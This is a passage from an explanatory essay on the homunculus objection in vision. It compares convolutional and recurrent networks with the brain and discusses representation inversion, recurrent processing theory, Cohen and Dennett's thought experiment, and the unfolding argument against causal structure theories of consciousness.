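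Something similar happens in the brain's ventral stream, the series of visual areas most involved in recognizing objects. Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, explain that successive areas preserve less and less of the retina's layout. They also report that early layers of convolutional networks predict activity in early visual areas well, and that later layers do the same for later areas. The match is loose, since people and networks make mistakes on different images. But it gives some reason to doubt that the brain needs a picture at the end of the process, since the network doesn't need one.

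Yet researchers have recovered recognizable pictures even from the layers that have no rows and columns. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded the activity Φ₀ that a photograph produced at one stage of a close copy of AlexNet. Starting from random noise, a computer then adjusted the pixels of a new image x to make this quantity as small as possible:

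‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures how far the new image's activity Φ(x) is from the original activity. R(x) penalizes extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without such a penalty, little in the formula would favor images that look like photographs.

They did this with 100 photographs at each of the network's 20 processing steps. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked like slightly blurred photographs. Those from the later layers had parts similar to the original's, but in a different arrangement. A picture of a flamingo, for example, was reconstructed as several flamingos or pieces of flamingo in different places and sizes. The pooling unit in the five-pixel network loses information about position in much the same way.

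The average error at the last layer was only 8.5 percent, which means that the reconstruction and the original produced nearly the same scores, relative to the typical difference between two photographs' scores. It doesn't measure how alike the images looked. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the penalty, the error fell to about 5 percent, but the images barely resembled anything natural, so any likeness to a photograph came partly from the penalty.

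Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a separate network for each layer to reconstruct the photograph from that layer's activity. Training minimized the squared difference between the network's output and the original pixels. The expected error is lowest when the output is the average of all the images that could have caused the activity, weighted by how likely each one is.

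The five-pixel network shows what such averages look like. If all 32 rows are equally likely, the best reconstruction from the rectified row [0, 1, 0, 0] is the average of the six rows that produce it:

[0.5, 0, 1, 0.67, 0.33]

The edge is sharp and everything else is some shade of gray. The best reconstruction from the final 1 is the average of 26 rows:

[0.42, 0.46, 0.50, 0.54, 0.58]

This is a gray smear that gets slightly brighter toward the right. None of the 26 rows looks anything like it, because their pixels are all black or white.

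Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed blurry pictures with the right colors and with objects in roughly the right positions, even from AlexNet's 1,000 final scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the upper layers had lost both. The two methods produced different pictures from almost the same network, so we can't simply assume that a reconstruction is the picture the layer contained.

### Defining a representation by what one can read from it

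Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, build the choice of method into their definition of representation. On their account, a pattern of activity h represents a signal s if a readout procedure π recovers s from it:

h represents s if and only if π(h) = s

What caused the activity doesn't determine what it represents, which avoids Fodor's problem. Suppose someone sees a rope but reports a snake. If their report is the readout, the activity in their visual cortex represents a snake and misrepresents the rope.

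Many patterns can represent the same signal on this definition. To find out how many, Onoo and colleagues recorded the activity that 64 photographs produced in VGG19, a convolutional network with 16 convolutional layers. They added random noise to the activity at ten levels and then tried to recover each photograph through 10,000 rounds of adjustment. They measured how much the noise changed the activity by correlation distance, which is 0 for a perfectly correlated pattern and 1 for an uncorrelated one. The "representation size" for a photograph is the greatest distance at which the recovered picture still closely matched the original.

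The average size was 0.81 in the first layer, so the photographs could be recovered despite a great deal of noise. It fell to 0.73 in the fifth layer, 0.40 in the ninth and 0.11 in the thirteenth, and varied widely between photographs in the last two. The recovery method could remove some noise by itself, because it favored natural-looking images. When the researchers applied it to noisy photographs without the network, the size was 0.32. Redundancy in the network is therefore a good explanation of the results in the early layers, where the size was much greater than 0.32, but not in the thirteenth.

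Onoo and colleagues found similar robustness in the lower layers of two transformers, a different kind of network. Photographs that VGG19 classified correctly also had larger sizes than those it got wrong, although that comparison used only eight of each.

They conclude that these networks keep fine detail while also forming abstract categories. Their results support this if "keep" means that the detail can be recovered. But in these experiments, a computer recovered it by running the network and correcting its guess thousands of times. VGG19 labels a photograph in one pass, and nothing in it performs this repeated correction.

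What a row represents depends on the choice of readout, even for a five-pixel image. If π is the rest of the small network, which checks whether the largest number in the rectified row is above 0.5, then [0, 1, 0, 0], [1, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 0.6, 0, 0] all represent only the presence of a left edge. If π is instead an engineer who works out where the edge was, the first two rows represent different things. The definition allows both readouts, but only the first describes what the network does with the row. Consumer accounts such as Millikan's would count only a user that belongs to the system. Onoo and colleagues draw on her account, but theirs is considerably more permissive.

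### The experimenter's decoder as a false viewer

The eighth layer receives only 4,096 numbers from the seventh. A researcher can use a decoder to turn those numbers into a picture of a dog, but the researcher, not the eighth layer, sees that picture.

Dosovitskiy and Brox's experiments show how large the difference can be between what a decoder recovers from a network and what the network uses. They changed the color of an apple in a photograph from red to green or blue, and their decoder recovered the color from AlexNet's final scores each time. Setting the five highest scores to zero changed the reconstruction little, while keeping only those five made it much worse. Most of the information about the picture was therefore in the other 995 scores, but AlexNet's label depends only on which score is highest. The apple's color affected the scores, so the network used color in computing them,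 but it made no further use of the traces that the decoder picked up.

A decoder can also add information that the representation lacks. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one on an older type of image description that records the directions of edges but no color. The decoder still often gave grass, trees and sky the right colors, because it had learned what colors they usually are. Researchers who looked only at its output might have concluded that the description contained color.

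Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings from the brain. de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, argue that much of the field treats the experimenter as the receiver of the brain's signals, when it should ask what the rest of the cortex can do with them. Their example is a thermostat wired to a heater. The heater might stay on for as long as current flows, or each burst of current might toggle it on or off. Someone who measured only the current, however precisely, could not tell how it affected the heater.

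The usual safeguard is a very simple decoder. A linear decoder only adds up weighted signals, which a single downstream neuron could do in one step, so it seems to recover only what the brain could use. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, reply that even a linear decoder will use any difference between two conditions, including accidents of how the scanner samples the tissue. They cite a study in which decoders identified visual motion with 86 percent accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65 percent from an area that specializes in motion. Someone judging by the decoders alone would have picked the wrong area as the specialist. They conclude that successful decoding is not, by itself, good evidence of what a brain area represents.

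This problem is less severe in an artificial network, because researchers can compare what a decoder recovers with what the network then does. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. AlexNet's label matched the shape for only 16.4 percent of these images and the texture for 41.8 percent. Yet decoders could extract more information about shape from the later layers of such networks than the networks used in their labels.

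In Hermann and colleagues' images, shape and texture conflicted, which rarely happens in ordinary photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or color from images to see how much the networks depended on each. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, so the earlier experiment does not show that these networks ignore shape in general. There is still a gap between what a decoder could recover and what the networks answered, at least for images in which the two cues conflict.

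### A camera that recognizes faces

According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Why Do People, But Not Cameras, Consciously See?* (2014), the neuroscientist Victor Lamme pointed out in a talk that a camera can find a face in a picture, recognize it, put a name below it, and wait until everybody smiles before taking the photograph. But people generally don't assume that the camera has conscious sensations of its photographs.

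The homunculus objection doesn't apply to the camera, because an engineer could explain how it works without mentioning a viewer. One process uses the pattern of pixels to find a face, another uses the face to find a name, and the shutter responds to smiles. If the camera doesn't see, then a system can avoid the regress completely and still not be conscious. Likewise, AlexNet's chain of simple readers is no reason to think that the network experiences the objects it recognizes.

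Someone who thinks that even simple devices have some experience could reject the assumption that the camera doesn't see. People provide better evidence that recognition can occur without conscious sight. In a 2012 experiment, Lamme and colleagues showed each eye a pattern of lines. Some pairs of patterns combined into a visible face, and others combined into a uniform texture that hid the face. A brain area specialized for faces responded in both cases.

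*Neural Reconstruction in Disorders of Consciousness* (2026) describes a patient whose face area responded to faces while doctors considered the patient vegetative. After recovering, the patient gave reports suggesting that they had not experienced seeing any faces at the time. The paper therefore warns against treating an accurate reconstruction of a face from brain activity as proof that the patient saw it. The reconstruction shows only that the brain encoded the face, just as a reconstruction from AlexNet could show only that the network encoded the image.

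Lamme's explanation is that the camera's pixels and modules work independently, while the parts of a brain that consciously sees something interact. In the 2012 experiment, activity lasted longer when people could see the face, and the face area interacted more strongly with other visual areas. Independence describes a camera's sensor better than a convolutional network, whose later layers combine information from most of the photograph. But in a feedforward network, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so detecting a face in a late layer cannot change how an early layer responds to the same photograph. Recurrent processing theory, which Lamme defends, holds that conscious vision requires feedback from later to earlier stages.

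## What changes when later layers feed back to earlier ones

Part B of a network is downstream of part A if a path of arrows leads from A to B. Mathematicians call this reachability in a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. When the arrows form a loop, every part of the loop is downstream of every other part.

If no path through a network returns to its starting point, the parts can be ordered by which are downstream of which. When layer 5 is downstream of layer 2, layer 2 is not downstream of layer 5. Filters in the same layer have no order between them. At least one part must have nothing downstream of it, because a path can never revisit a part and the number of parts is finite.

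If layer 5 also feeds back to layer 2, there is a path from each of layers 2 to 5 to all the others and back to itself. Each of these layers can then use the others' results, and no layer is the last to do so.

With feedback, no layer in the loop is the last stage of processing, but the network as a whole may still have one. If layer 5 also feeds a label unit that sends nothing back, that unit is downstream of everything else.

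### Two units in a loop

The smallest useful example has an early unit, a, and a late unit, b. The image supplies a constant input of 1 to the early unit. At each time step, a adds this input to half of b's previous activity, and b copies a's previous activity:

a(t+1) = 1 + 0.5·b(t)

b(t+1) = a(t)

Both units start at 0.

| Step | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
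| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

With the feedback, both units approach 2 instead of settling at 1. In the limit, b equals a, so a = 1 + 0.5·a, which gives a = 2. Half of the early unit's final activity then comes from the image and half from the later unit, which takes the early unit's activity as input.

Not every loop settles down like this. Velarde, Makse and Parra (2023), in *Architecture of the brain's visual system enhances network stability and performance*, give a general test, which is to put the connection weights in a matrix and find its eigenvalues, the factors by which certain patterns of activity grow or shrink at each step. If every eigenvalue has a size below 1, the activity converges. Here the matrix is

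M = [0, 0.5; 1, 0]

and its eigenvalues are ±√0.5, or about ±0.71. The distance from 2 therefore halves every two steps. If the feedback weight were 1 instead of 0.5, a and b would grow forever. Velarde and colleagues compare instability in a biological network to the runaway excitation of an epileptic seizure.

The same two units take part in every time step of the loop, whereas the homunculus regress needs a new viewer at every stage, and each viewer's seeing has to be explained by the next. The loop can be described so that it sounds like the regress, because the late unit responds to the early unit, which responds to the late unit's response, and so on without end. But every number in the loop follows from the numbers one step earlier, and the first ones follow from the input and the starting values. Anne's bag of sugar was mysterious because nobody in the line of lenders had any sugar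 to begin with. In the loop, the image supplies input at every step, and each trip round adds half as much as the one before, so the total approaches 2 (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2).

Neither unit's rule involves seeing. The early unit, for example, halves a number and adds 1. The loop therefore doesn't replace an infinite regress with a circular explanation, as a critic might claim. That criticism would be fair against a theory on which a sees because b looks at it, and b sees because a looks at b, since explaining seeing by seeing is no better in a circle than in an infinite regress.

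The same defense works for a feedforward chain, where the layers that take in other layers' output also do nothing but arithmetic. The regress stops in both cases because these layers are not viewers. Feedback also removes the end point from the visual layers, so someone who thinks they must deliver a finished image to a viewer at the end of the line can't find that end among them.

### Hard images

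In the primate visual system, activity sweeps forward for roughly the first 150 milliseconds after an image appears, and feedback has more influence after that. Kreiman and Serre write in *Beyond the feedforward sweep* that the forward sweep builds a coarse representation good enough for quick categorization. The division is approximate because the two kinds of processing overlap, but it suggests that feedback should matter most for images the forward sweep handles badly.

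Kohitij Kar, James DiCarlo and colleagues showed the same pictures to people, monkeys and a feedforward convolutional network, and picked out the ones that the primates recognized easily and the network got wrong. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in 2019 that the brain took about 30 milliseconds longer to process these images than others that had seemed just as easy. Adding recurrent connections to artificial networks also made these images much easier for them to recognize. The delay is indirect evidence of feedback in the brain, because extra processing without feedback would also take time. Kar compared the brain's recurrent connections to the additional layers that engineers stack on feedforward networks.

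Artificial networks allow a more direct comparison because researchers can add one kind of connection at a time. In *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021) trained small networks to name a handwritten digit when other digits covered between 20 and 80 percent of it. The recurrent networks had two convolutional layers and ran for four time steps on each image. Because extra connections add weights to train, the researchers also built larger feedforward networks to make the comparison fair.

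| Network | Trainable numbers | Errors, digit anywhere | Errors, digit centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, two layers | 9,898 | 51.3% | 43.2% |
| Feedforward, larger filters | 38,410 | 42.9% | 30.5% |
| Feedforward, four layers | 28,394 | 33.8% | 16.0% |
| Two layers with feedback | 19,146 | 31.5% | 19.9% |
| Two layers with lateral connections | 28,394 | 25.2% | 18.0% |
| Two layers with both | 37,642 | 24.5% | 17.3% |

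When the digit could appear anywhere, every recurrent network beat every feedforward one. But most of the improvement came from lateral connections, and adding feedback to them reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point. (A two-layer network has room for two lateral connections but only one feedback connection.) On the easier task, where the digit was always in the center, the four-layer feedforward network did best.

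The networks produced an answer at every time step, so Ernst and colleagues could watch the answers change. For roughly a fifth of the test images, the networks changed their first answer at later steps. In one case, the network with both kinds of connection labeled a partly hidden 2 first as a 5, then as a 2. Over the four steps, its activity became more like its response to an unobstructed digit, and the parts of the image that most influenced its answer narrowed toward the target digit.

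The output layer read the loop with the same weights at all four steps, so the corrections did not require a better reader. Its answers improved because the earlier layers sent it different input.

In another test, they trained recurrent networks on unobstructed digits and then showed them sequences of 40 images in which one digit gradually turned into another, such as a 9 into a 4. For every recurrent network, the image at which the answer changed depended on the direction of the sequence. People show the same effect with a series of drawings that turns a man's face into a kneeling woman, and psychologists call it perceptual hysteresis. A purely feedforward network has no activity left over from the previous image, so it gives each image the same label in either direction.

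The networks' behavior shows that their earlier responses affect how they treat the next image. Despite the resemblance, it gives no reason to think that anything in them sees a 9. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 also shows hysteresis, because whether the heating is on at 20 degrees depends on what the temperature was before.

Recurrence helps in a different way when a task requires following something across an image. Kreiman and Serre describe a test called Pathfinder, in which a network judges whether a line connects two markers. Feedforward networks needed more layers as the lines got longer, probably because a unit in a late layer needed input from a patch of the image containing the whole line. A single layer with many lateral connections did better than all the feedforward networks in the comparison, including some with orders of magnitude more weights.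 In such a layer, activity can spread from neighbor to neighbor, so a longer line requires more steps instead of more layers.

Velarde and colleagues added longer-range feedback to a convolutional network for ordinary photographs. The network got better at detecting small objects, and its classifications became more robust to noise in the images. Both improvements grew as the network ran for more steps.

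### Making sense of an input by rebuilding it

Some researchers have proposed a loop as the solution to the homunculus problem. In *Towards a theory of consciousness*, Lőrincz and Szirtes describe the problem as one of interpretation. An internal representation supposedly means nothing without an interpreter, but the interpreter produces another representation, which needs its own interpreter.

They ask how the *input* makes sense, because they think it is a mistake to ask how the representation does. Their answer is that an input makes sense when the system has received similar inputs before and can use its internal representation to regenerate this one. In their network, the top part holds a representation and reconstructs the input from it. The bottom part subtracts this reconstruction from the real input. The difference, or error, goes back up and corrects the representation, which then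 produces a better reconstruction, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the input is a single number, 10, the representation is h, and the reconstruction is always 2h. At each step the network adds a quarter of the error to h. Starting from h = 0, the reconstructions are 0, 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, approaching 10 as h approaches 5. The process could continue forever, but each step needs only one subtraction, two multiplications and an addition. Lőrincz and Szirtes say that this turns the fallacy into a problem of stability and convergence, the kind of problem an eigenvalue test can settle.

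The proposal also led to predictions about the brain. New inputs should take longer to reconstruct than familiar ones, so the brain could use the speed of reconstruction to tell whether it had met something before. Lőrincz and his collaborators matched the parts of their model to the hippocampus and nearby regions, which are important for memory. The model required one region to have adjustable delays and another to stay active after its stimulus ended. Later experiments found both, though a co-author of the model took part in the experiment on delays.

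The feedback loop is a weaker answer to the homunculus objection than it seems, though. Lőrincz and Szirtes note that once the network has learned an input perfectly, its first representation already regenerates the input, so the network needs no correction and can work in an essentially feedforward way. If the input still makes sense in that case, repeated correction cannot be what stopped the regress. Once again, the regress stopped because the operations are simple. Lőrincz and Szirtes also define making sense rather broadly. A program that compresses and restores photographs meets the second half of their definition, but few people would say that the photographs make sense to the program. Lőrincz and Szirtes themselves write that resolving the fallacy will not explain consciousness.

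Predictive-coding networks work similarly. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer before it, and the network uses the errors to correct its predictions. Pang and colleagues used one in 2021 to study the Kanizsa square, an illusion in which four black discs with a wedge missing from each appear to mark the corners of a bright square. Most people see faint edges between the discs, where the page is blank. They first trained the network to reconstruct natural images, then to tell real squares from discs whose wedges pointed in random directions. When they showed it the illusion for the first time, the network classified the image as a square more often with predictive feedback than without. The brightness of its reconstructions also changed where people see the illusory square.

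In the decoding experiments on AlexNet, researchers supplied the decoder that turned activity into a picture. This network uses its reconstructions to calculate errors, so they are part of its own processing and better evidence of what it represents. It doesn't follow that the network experiences bright edges, and Dennett and his critics disagree about whether a brain has to paint in such edges at all.

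### Early visual cortex as a blackboard

If later areas can change the activity of earlier ones, the early visual cortex may do more than pass information on. Pieter Roelfsema and Floris de Lange proposed in 2016 that it works as a blackboard, which higher areas read and write on. Early areas keep the most detailed map of the visual field, so they are a good place to mark which parts of a scene belong together. Higher areas that don't use each other's signals directly can also exchange information this way, by responding to each other's marks.

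In 1998, Roelfsema, Lamme and a colleague trained monkeys to follow one of two curves. Neurons in the primary visual cortex responded more strongly to pieces of the chosen curve than to pieces of the other. The difference appeared only after the neurons' initial response, which suggests that it came from lateral connections or feedback. Another part of the brain could then use the stronger responses as marks to find the whole curve without tracing it again.

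The blackboard proposal doesn't require a viewer, though the word "blackboard" could suggest one. An area reads the board if the marks affect its activity, and writes on it if its activity affects the marks. The primary visual cortex, which serves as the blackboard, is the first cortical area to receive most visual signals, and its later activity depends on areas that have already used its earlier activity. This makes it poorly suited to holding a finished picture for a viewer.

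### Experience without a further reader

Recurrent processing theory holds that feedback is the basis of experience. *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (Lamme, 2006) divides what happens after an image reaches the eye into three stages. First, signals sweep forward through the visual areas, taking about 10 milliseconds at each level. Within 100 to 150 milliseconds, neurons throughout the brain have responded to features such as color, motion and faces, but the person has not yet seen anything. Then higher and lower visual areas begin to exchange signals. According to Lamme, this exchange is enough for visual experience. If it spreads to the front of the brain and to language areas, the person can also report what they see.

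In Lamme's theory, the second stage doesn't need a viewer to be an experience. Lamme therefore rejects, at least for experience, the downstream-viewer argument's premise that an image does nothing for its owner until something takes it in. Areas linked by feedback do respond to each other's activity, but they do so as parts of the experience rather than as viewers of it.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from magnetic stimulation, in which a pulse at the scalp briefly disturbs the brain beneath it. *A new low*, Kozuch's defense of the theory, describes an experiment Pascual-Leone and Walsh published in 2001. Stimulating a motion area called V5 normally makes people see a small moving flash. When a second pulse suppressed the primary visual cortex about 25 milliseconds later, they saw no flash. Signals from V5 would have been reaching the primary visual cortex at about that time, so the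 second pulse may have broken the loop. Critics of similar experiments argue that such pulses may interfere with the forward sweep instead. They also think inhibition between neurons, without any loops, could explain masking, in which a second image makes the first one invisible.

These experiments concern whether feedback is necessary for experience, but it is harder to show that feedback within the visual areas is sufficient. In one study that Lamme discusses, people looked for white vowels in a stream of letters while squares made of texture sometimes appeared around it. Afterwards, half of them said they had seen no squares. Their brains had still shown signs of recurrent processing in response to the squares, though only in visual areas. Lamme thinks that these people may have seen the squares without attending to them or remembering them. If their reports are accurate, however, recurrent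 processing took place without experience of the squares.

Lamme gives two further reasons for tying consciousness to recurrence rather than to activity at the front of the brain. Masked images can activate the front of the brain even when people don't report seeing them, so activity there isn't enough for consciousness. Recurrence also makes connected neurons active at the same time, which triggers the lasting changes in their connections that underlie learning. A single forward sweep doesn't trigger these changes.

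The second reason, that recurrence matters because it changes the brain, applies poorly to artificial networks. Ernst and colleagues' networks exchange signals between layers while naming a digit, but their weights stay fixed until someone trains them again, so they lack the feature that this reason depends on. If recurrence is enough by itself, the theory seems to imply that the two-unit loop, which only halves, adds and copies, has experience. Defenders avoid this by adding conditions. Kozuch's first formulation requires loops between the primary visual cortex and a higher brain area. It remains open which such conditions, if any, a machine could meet.

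The neuroscientist Semir Zeki places experience even earlier. Michel and Doerig, in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, quote his view that "processing sites are also perceptual sites". On this view, activity in the area that processes color is already a small-scale consciousness of color, and activity in the motion area is a small-scale consciousness of motion. The brain later combines them into the unified scene that people can describe. The color area doesn't have to send its results anywhere for someone to see color, so Zeki's account requires neither an inner viewer nor feedback.

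Both theories have trouble with cases where a later stimulus changes what people say they saw earlier. If a red disc appears for 20 milliseconds and a green disc replaces it, people report one yellow disc. The brain must have represented the red, because people easily see a red disc shown alone for just as long. Zeki's view seems to imply that they also saw red. Lamme can reply that the colors merged before recurrent processing began.

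That reply is less convincing when the merging takes longer. In another experiment, people watched a stream of vertical bars. One bar near the beginning had its lower half shifted slightly to one side, and people could say which side about 75 percent of the time. When a later bar had the opposite shift, their accuracy fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. They saw only a combination of the two shifts, even after being told where to look. This happened with gaps between the two bars of up to 290 milliseconds for everyone and 450 milliseconds for half of the participants. Local recurrent processing usually starts within 150 milliseconds, so it apparently had plenty of time to make the first shift conscious before the second appeared.

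A defender could say that people did experience the first shift but lost access to it. Michel and Doerig object to this answer because it sets aside people's reports of whether they saw something, and the evidence for local theories comes largely from experiments that rely on such reports. Kozuch has also examined these results and concludes that nothing so far requires more than minor changes to the theory.

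### A color area that nothing else can use

If experience needs no reader outside the visual areas, it should survive when every outside reader is gone. Cohen and Dennett imagined such a case in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011). Surgeons cut the connections from a patient's color areas to the higher parts of the brain but leave the activity inside the color areas exactly as it was. Information about shape, motion and brightness still reaches the higher parts. The surgeons then show the patient a red apple.

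The patient recognizes the apple but says that it has no color. Cohen and Dennett also rule out subtler effects, such as red making the patient tense, since even slight tension would mean that the color was affecting something else. The color areas still meet the conditions of a local theory, whether it requires recurrence or only activity in the right place. The theorist therefore has to say that the patient is experiencing red, although the patient sincerely denies it and nothing they do or feel depends on it. Cohen and Dennett ask what could count against a theory that survives this result, and they conclude that such theories lie outside science.

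They also consider connecting the isolated areas to a loudspeaker. They think the loudspeaker would produce no reports, because it can't select a thought or put it into words. A more sophisticated device that could do both would probably produce reports of color. But in their view, it would do so by supplying the functions that make the color conscious, rather than by revealing an experience that was already there.

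Cohen and Dennett thus bring back the need for something to take in the representation. They describe an observer as made up of many functions, such as attention, memory and decision-making. None of these has to see the apple for itself, so they are not committed to an inner viewer. The patient doesn't have to be able to move either, since a completely paralyzed person could still attend to the color and remember it.

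Ned Block does not defend the existence of experiences that nothing could ever access. *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011) relies on George Sperling's 1960 experiment, in which people briefly saw three rows of four letters. They could name only three or four of the twelve. But if a tone indicated which row to report after the letters had disappeared, they could name three or four from any row, so about ten letters must still have been available. Block argues that people consciously see nearly all of the letters but can access only a few. Each letter is accessible, even though they are not all accessible together. Sperling's experiment therefore involves nothing like the color area, whose contents can never be accessed.

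Cohen and Dennett explain the same results by saying that the brain stores most of the letters unconsciously until the tone directs attention to them. Block answers that there is no independent evidence for such a detailed unconscious store, and that people insist they saw all the letters. The philosopher Richard Brown, in *The Overflow Cup Runneth Over*, doubts that the lottery comparison helps Block much, because Block's account still requires some experiences that a person can't access at the time. Brown does agree with Block that researchers should judge theories by the evidence as a whole and not by whether a single experiment could refute them.

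Lamme's 2006 article supports a bolder reply. He thinks evidence from the brain should count as much as what people say. If clear cases of seeing always involve recurrent processing and clear cases of not seeing never do, researchers could use recurrence to decide the doubtful cases, as biologists classified dolphins as mammals even though they look like fish. The patient's denial would then be one piece of evidence among others. Cohen and Dennett would object that the clear cases all depend on reports, which come from the functions that the operation disconnects. The clear cases therefore fit the rule that experience requires recurrence no better than the rule that it requires both recurrence and access. Block called this the methodological puzzle of consciousness research in 2007, because classifying the cases requires already knowing whether access is part of consciousness.

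The patient's denial may be weaker evidence than it appears. Kozuch (2015), in *The Received Method for Ruling Out Brain Areas from Being NCC* (NCC stands for neural correlates of consciousness), argues that if a brain area's contents are inaccessible, they will be missing from people's reports whether or not they are conscious. For the color area, this means

P(denial | red experienced) = P(denial | red not experienced) = 1

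The denial is equally likely whether or not the isolated area is conscious, so it doesn't show that the area is unconscious. But Kozuch's argument also supports Cohen and Dennett's complaint that no report could test the claim that the area is conscious. It also raises a problem for ordinary research, because neuroscientists use missing reports to rule out brain areas, including the primary visual cortex, as the basis of experience.

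How much the thought experiment proves also depends on what counts as a function. Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, points out that Cohen and Dennett removed every effect of the color area, including emotional ones. At most, they showed that science cannot study experience that has no function. A less complete operation might leave the patient unable to report or reason about red but still tense in front of a red apple. Someone could hold that this patient experiences red, and Cohen and Dennett's argument would not refute that view, because the color area still affects the patient.

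With a line of code, an engineer could delete the connections from the second layer to the output in Ernst and colleagues' networks and let the two layers go on exchanging signals about a half-hidden digit 2. Because the output sends nothing back, the activity in the loop would be exactly the same as before, but the network would no longer identify the digit. If local recurrence is enough for experience, the deletion would not change what the network experienced. If experience requires access, the network would have lost one of the few uses it made of the image. Measuring every number in the network before and after the deletion would not show which view is correct.

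## Whether unrolling the loops brings back a final viewer

No layer in a loop comes last, so feedback seems to leave no place for a final viewer. Engineers can "unroll" the loop by rewriting it as a one-way chain that goes through the same numbers. This chain has an end, so unrolling might bring back a place for the viewer.

Take the two-unit loop, in which a adds half of b's last value to an input of 1 and b copies a. To unroll four steps, make four copies of each unit, one per step, and let each copy take its input from the step before:

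```
step      1         2         3         4

a         1         1        1.5       1.5
             \   /     \   /     \   /
               X         X         X
             /   \     /   \     /   \
b         0         1         1        1.5
```

The input of 1 also goes to every copy of a. Each of the eight copies has the same activity that its original unit had at that step, so b still ends at 1.5. Only four of the copies affect that result. a₁ passes 1 to b₂, a₃ adds half of that to the input, and b₄ copies the sum.

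No signal returns to an earlier copy, so b₄ has nothing downstream of it. Unrolling has therefore brought back a last reader but not a viewer, because b₄ only copies a number, as b did in the loop.

### The limits of the copy

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, explain that any recurrent network that runs for a finite time has a feedforward equivalent. But the equivalent covers only as many steps as its builder chose. In the loop, b comes within 0.001 of 2 after 22 steps. A feedforward chain needs 44 units to do the same and two more for each further step, while the loop keeps using its original two. No finite chain can therefore match a loop that runs indefinitely.

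A recurrent network can also adjust how long it runs. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe one that stops as soon as its confidence in an answer is high enough, so it runs briefly on easy images and longer on hard ones. They point out that a recurrent network small enough to fit in a brain or a phone may become unworkably deep when unrolled.

*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* gives a higher estimate, suggesting that unrolling a human brain over a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical resources". This seems too pessimistic for step-by-step unrolling, where the number of neuron copies grows only in proportion to the number of steps. With 86 billion neurons and steps of one millisecond, unrolling 300 milliseconds would take about 26 trillion neuron copies, which is more than anyone could build but not an astronomical number.

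The usual way of training a recurrent network requires unrolling it, even though the finished network reuses the same units at every step. Some feedforward networks are already close to being unrolled loops. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte report that residual networks, a very deep type used for vision, are formally equivalent to recurrent ones if certain layers share weights, and that forcing those layers to share weights reduced their accuracy only slightly.

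### Circular wiring and circular explanation

Unrolling makes it hard to argue that the homunculus objection threatens feedforward networks but not networks with feedback, on the grounds that only a feedforward network has a last stage for a viewer to occupy. The loop and its unrolled copy compute the same values, so if the objection concerns what a network computes, it applies to both or to neither. If it concerns the physical wiring, anyone who treats the two differently has to explain why wiring would make an explanation circular.

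"What a network computes" must include the steps between input and output, not just which outputs go with which inputs. The Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine, played well because a chess player was hidden inside. A modern program could make exactly the same moves, but its play can be explained without a little man inside. So whether the homunculus objection applies depends on the steps between input and output, and unrolling preserves those steps.

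The unrolled copy makes it easy to see that a loop of connections isn't a circular explanation. The value of a₃ depends on b₂, which depends on a₁, which depends on the input, so no value depends on itself. Unrolling therefore shows that the loop never had a regress, and it doesn't introduce one.

### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) use a similar idea to argue against what they call causal structure theories, on which consciousness depends on how the parts of a system interact. Their two targets are recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory (IIT). IIT identifies consciousness with a quantity called Φ, which roughly measures how much the parts of a system affect one another as a single whole. Any feedforward network has a Φ of zero.

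The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in research on consciousness these are based on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to find.

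A causal structure theorist then has to say whether the feedforward system is conscious. If it is, the theory is false. If it isn't, the theory makes a claim that no experiment could check, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory lies outside science.

Their example is an implant that replaces the recurrent brain areas a person uses to process sound. The implant is feedforward but sends the rest of the brain exactly the same signals as before, so the person still says they enjoy the sound of the rain. According to a causal structure theory, they may no longer hear anything. This is the reverse of Cohen and Dennett's case of the isolated color area, where the patient denied an experience that the theory implied they had.

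Unfolding is looser than unrolling because the unfolded network doesn't have to go through the same steps as the original. Premise 2 rests on theorems that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function. For example, the two-unit loop eventually settles at twice its input, so a single unit that doubles its input would count as an unfolded version of it.

Doerig and colleagues also argue in the opposite direction, describing how to insert a device with high Φ into a feedforward network and then cancel its effect on the output. According to IIT, such a network could report seeing a cat while experiencing the smell of ham. In a conference paper, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018) gave the example of the knee-jerk reflex, which runs through a recurrent loop without any consciousness.

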